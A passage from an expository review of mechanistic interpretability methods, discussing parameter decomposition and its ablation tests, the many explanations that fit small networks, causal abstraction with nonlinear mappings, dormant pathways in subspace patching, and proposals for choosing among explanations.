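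If both inputs are 1, their difference is zero, so the first piece alone gives the right outputs, 4 and 4. If the inputs are 1 and −1, the second piece alone gives the right outputs, 2 and −2. But the same matrix can also be split into a piece with rows (3, 1) and (0, 0) and a piece with rows (0, 0) and (1, 3). With that split, the network needs both pieces for both pairs of inputs. So knowing that the pieces add up to the original weights is not enough to identify them.

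Bushnaq and colleagues impose four requirements:

- The pieces add up to the original weights. Any remainder becomes an extra piece, which the model must be able to do without.
- The model needs as few pieces as possible for any one input.
- The output stays the same when the experimenter ablates the unneeded pieces in any combination.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

A separate network gives each piece an importance between 0 and 1 at every token, to determine which pieces the model needs. The importance is the smallest fraction of the piece that has to remain. An experimenter can remove any amount of a piece with an importance of 0 and can reduce a piece with an importance of 0.3 to as little as 30 percent of its strength, but must leave a piece with an importance of 1 unchanged.

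#### Why "in any combination" is a strong test

A weaker test would remove all the unneeded pieces together. Suppose piece A adds 3 units to the score of the right answer and piece B subtracts 3. The weaker test could count both as unneeded because removing them together leaves the score unchanged, but the stricter test counts both as needed because removing only one changes the score by 3 units. The stricter test also detects backups, such as the attention heads that take over when others are missing. If the model works without A or without B but fails without both, at least one of them must count as needed.

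Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which someone invents a separate piece for every text in the training data and adjusts each piece until it reproduces the model's output on that text alone. This decomposition would look perfect if all the other pieces were removed each time, but it is only a lookup table and reveals nothing about how the model works. It fails the stricter test because leaving some of the other pieces in place would make the output wrong.

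The requirement resembles a double dissociation that has to hold after further damage. If the model needs piece A only for arithmetic and piece B only for grammar, removing A must leave grammar intact and removing B must leave arithmetic intact, whatever other unneeded pieces the experimenter has already removed. An ordinary double dissociation tests each removal in an otherwise intact system. The requirement applies only to pieces that the model doesn't need for a given input, so the pieces it does need can still interact strongly.

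### Results and failures of the decomposition

The model had 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them in its four layers. Bushnaq and colleagues split the 24 matrices in those layers into 38,912 pieces. They did not split the weights that convert tokens to and from lists of numbers. At the end of training, 9,972 pieces were still in use. The model needed an average of 205 pieces at each token, or 2.1 percent of those in use.

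The team measured how well the model predicted text with different pieces in place, leaving out the remainder:

| Pieces in place | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

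The last column shows how far the original model was through its training when it predicted text equally well. A model reduced to the pieces it supposedly needs performs like the original did about an eighth of the way through training, even though the errors look similar.

The team could not test every combination of the thousands of supposedly unneeded pieces, so it also searched for the most damaging combination. After 20 steps of this search, the predictions of the altered and original models diverged by 0.83 on a standard measure. The divergence rose to 3.84 after 80 steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of these pieces therefore strongly affect the model's predictions, and the decomposition does not meet its own strictest requirement.

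The same gap appeared when the team traced how the model closes a bracket after "< u , v". Fourteen pieces were enough to predict the closing bracket when the team removed all the others. When the team instead removed only the most damaging combination of those other pieces, the prediction failed completely. For a prediction earlier in the same text, a search that guarded against such combinations kept 162 pieces.

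Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition but doubt that complete robustness is desirable. Suppose 10,000 unneeded pieces each shift a score by 0.001 units, half of them up and half down. Removing all of them leaves the score unchanged, and removing a random half typically changes it by about 0.05 units. Removing only the 5,000 that push the score up lowers it by 5 units, so an adversary can produce a large change by combining thousands of tiny effects. The team suggests requiring robustness only to the ablations that researchers might realistically perform. That is sensible for practical work, but the pieces are then independent only with respect to a chosen set of interventions.

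Other results are more encouraging for parameter decomposition. When the team varied the number of pieces available from half to four times the original number, the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a layer's output from its input, used nearly all the units they were given. This suggests that transcoders split features while parameter decomposition doesn't. Parameter decomposition also predicted text better than transcoders with the same number of active parts, though this advantage disappeared when the team trained the methods on matching objectives.

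The pieces also span attention heads. Several heads in the second layer attend to recent tokens, and one pair of pieces seems to produce much of this behaviour in all of them. Of the pieces used to compute queries, only one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens when the team ablated it. Removing one head at a time would have disrupted only part of this operation.

To test separate modifiability, the team edited a single piece of the weights, active on the first character of emoticons, to make the model complete them all as a surprised face. They compared this edit with small adjustments to the weights trained to do the same thing. An adjustment trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text, but not on text in general. One trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects on both. The team admits that it chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few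 pieces devoted to them.

Some pieces also seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activity they read was strongly positive or strongly negative.

Christensen and Smith met a different problem when they applied an earlier version of the method to GPT-2 using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. They found pieces that were active only on one athlete's name, and suppressing these made the model less likely to name that athlete's sport, with much less effect on the other athlete's sport. But two sentences use so little of the model that a decomposition can reproduce its output through new computations in the unused weights, without describing the model's own computations. To discourage this, they replaced only a random selection of layers at a time during training.

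### Several explanations that pass the same tests

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests narrow the possibilities to one explanation of a network. They trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. The first network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

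Many algorithms compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then answers yes if at least one is but not both. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then answers yes if either is true. The two algorithms give the same answers through different intermediate steps, so a researcher might hope to tell them apart by looking inside the network.

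The team first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logical operation, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. Suppose, for instance, that a unit's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one input is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit computes "at least one" if activity above 0.5 counts as "yes", but "both" if only activity above 1.5 counts.

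The team also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like their intermediate steps. They tested each match by changing the activity there and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had matches that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the team started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

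These counts depend on what the team accepted as an explanation. A circuit passed if it worked with everything else removed, which is the weaker of the two ablation tests above. Many of the 85 would probably fail if they had to work with any part of the rest of the network left in place. The 159 matches between algorithms and activity are harder to dismiss, because they had already passed a test based on interventions. It is still unclear how much of this applies to language models, whose circuits nobody can enumerate.

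### Matching any algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a formal account of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. The researcher pairs each variable in the algorithm with part of the network's activity, then runs the network on two inputs, copies the activity for one variable from the second run into the first, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. For sentences like "After John and Mary sat down to lunch, John passed the salt to", the variable might record whether the second part begins with the first name or the second. Copying in the activity from a sentence whose second part begins with the second name should change the answer from "Mary" to "John".

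The relevant part of the activity doesn't have to be a set of neurons. Researchers first transform the activity with a mapping, which they train to make the swaps succeed. Most use linear mappings, but the definition allows any mapping that can be reversed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted mappings, any algorithm for a task matches any network, under five assumptions:

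- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activity in every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions roughly explain why this is possible. Because every input produces distinct activity, a complicated enough mapping can identify the exact input and assign the values that the algorithm's variables should have for it. A swap creates a new combination of values, which the mapping can convert into a pattern of activity that produces the required output, because such a pattern always exists. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

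Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable and show that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights if one ignores rounding. The proof covers only swaps between values that real inputs produce, but these are the swaps that researchers normally test.

Their experiments also included networks that couldn't do the task, which the theorem didn't cover. Language models with random weights perfectly matched an algorithm for the sentences about two names when the mapping was flexible and nonlinear. So a perfect score doesn't show that a model can do the task, let alone how it does it. But in a simpler task, comparing pairs of numbers, the score for one algorithm stayed at about 50 percent with every mapping, probably because none of the mappings was powerful enough.

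### Switching on a dormant pathway

A linear mapping can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied subspace patching in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* In this method, a researcher replaces the activity in one subspace with its value from another input. They showed that the output can change as if the researcher had altered a feature, even though the network doesn't normally use that subspace to carry the feature, because the patch can activate a parallel pathway that is usually dormant.

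An imaginary network with three units shows how this can happen. Its input is x, and its output should also be x.

| Unit | Normal activity | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | none |
| 2 | always 0 | twice its activity |
| 3 | x | its activity |

In this network, x actually affects the output through unit 3. Suppose a researcher runs the network with x = 1 and patches in the average of units 1 and 2 from a run with x = 5. To raise the average from 0.5 to 2.5, the patch adds 2 to both units, so the three activities become 3, 2 and 1. The output, which is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if x were 5. The researcher would conclude that this direction carries x to the output, although unit 1, the only one of the two units that carries x, doesn't affect the output.

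The inference assumes that the patch doesn't activate a pathway that the network otherwise leaves unused. In this example, the researcher could test this by patching units 1 and 2 one at a time, since neither patch alone would change the output. Makelov and colleagues conclude that it takes further evidence to show that the subspace is the right one, not that subspace patching is useless for interpretation.

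According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and others reply that an explanation of this kind can still help people predict and control a network. In the example, someone can change the output to 5 by patching the wrong direction, but they could not use the result to predict what happens when unit 3 fails.

### Ways to narrow the choice

The most direct response to Sutter's theorem is to restrict the mapping. In the largest language model that Sutter and colleagues tested, an eight-layer nonlinear mapping scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training, even before the model had learned anything. Linear mappings scored nearly perfectly only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy, so those scores could distinguish a model that does the task from one that doesn't. The three families of transformations that Saha and colleagues compared are restrictions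 of the same kind.

Linear mappings can miss information, because a network may store some of it nonlinearly. In the task with pairs of numbers, linear mappings scored much lower in the third layer than in the first two, while a nonlinear mapping did well in all three. Either the third layer held the information in a form that linear mappings couldn't capture, or the nonlinear mapping supplied what the layer lacked. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping should be. Testing the same kind of mapping on an untrained network at least shows how much of the score the mapping can produce by itself.

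Testing on new inputs should also help, since the theorem shows only that a suitable mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on other inputs. But the new inputs probably need to differ in kind from the old ones, because Sutter and colleagues scored their mappings on examples held back from training and random networks still passed. A harder test might use names or sentence structures absent from the mapping's training data.

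Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose choosing the shortest description among those that are faithful enough. Faithfulness here means that the explanation of each part lets someone reconstruct what that part does to within a set tolerance, so getting the final output right isn't enough. The length is

description of the wiring + description of the parts + cost of interpreting the parts

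Suppose one decomposition takes 1,000 bits to describe and 300 to interpret. A more compact one takes 700 bits to describe but 500 to interpret, because its parts are less familiar. The second is better because its total is 1,200 bits rather than 1,300. If it took 700 bits to interpret, its total would be 1,400, and the first would be better.

This gives a reason to reject the mappings in Sutter's theorem, because a mapping that works like a lookup table would take an enormous number of bits to describe. It is less useful for choosing among explanations of similar length. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they question whether one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. How hard an explanation is to interpret also depends on who is interpreting it. Gauderis and colleagues can guarantee that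 compression improves an explanation only by choosing a code in which parts with shorter descriptions are also easier to interpret, and they report no experiments. Bushnaq and colleagues, who also look for short descriptions, say that they lack a general measure of how simple a piece is.

Lin and Liu's proposal is more modest. They want researchers who make causal claims to number their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They argue that a good score on a test is no substitute for this:

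| Method | Typical score | Assumption it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | change in the output | the effect doesn't pass through a dormant pathway |
| Sparse autoencoders | change in behaviour when a feature is turned up | the features are the network's own and can't be divided further |
| Causal abstraction | share of swaps that give the predicted result | the search found a real match and didn't create one |

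Lin and Liu examined 10 papers closely, of which 6 discussed their assumptions in part and 4 didn't state them. Five of the 10 used a score to support a causal claim without treating the two as separate questions, 3 did so in part, and 2 kept them separate. Lin and Liu also had two people code 30 papers. Between 19 and 26 of these relied on a score in this way, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. The coders found no section on assumptions in any of the 30, but they read only titles, abstracts and basic details, so they were unlikely to find one. They agreed on how much a paper disclosed only 57 percent of the time.

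Stating assumptions doesn't reduce the number of explanations that fit a network, but it lets other researchers test those assumptions. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition assumes that the combinations they tried in their search for damaging ones are representative of those they didn't try. They showed how badly this assumption can fail by extending the search from 20 steps to 320.
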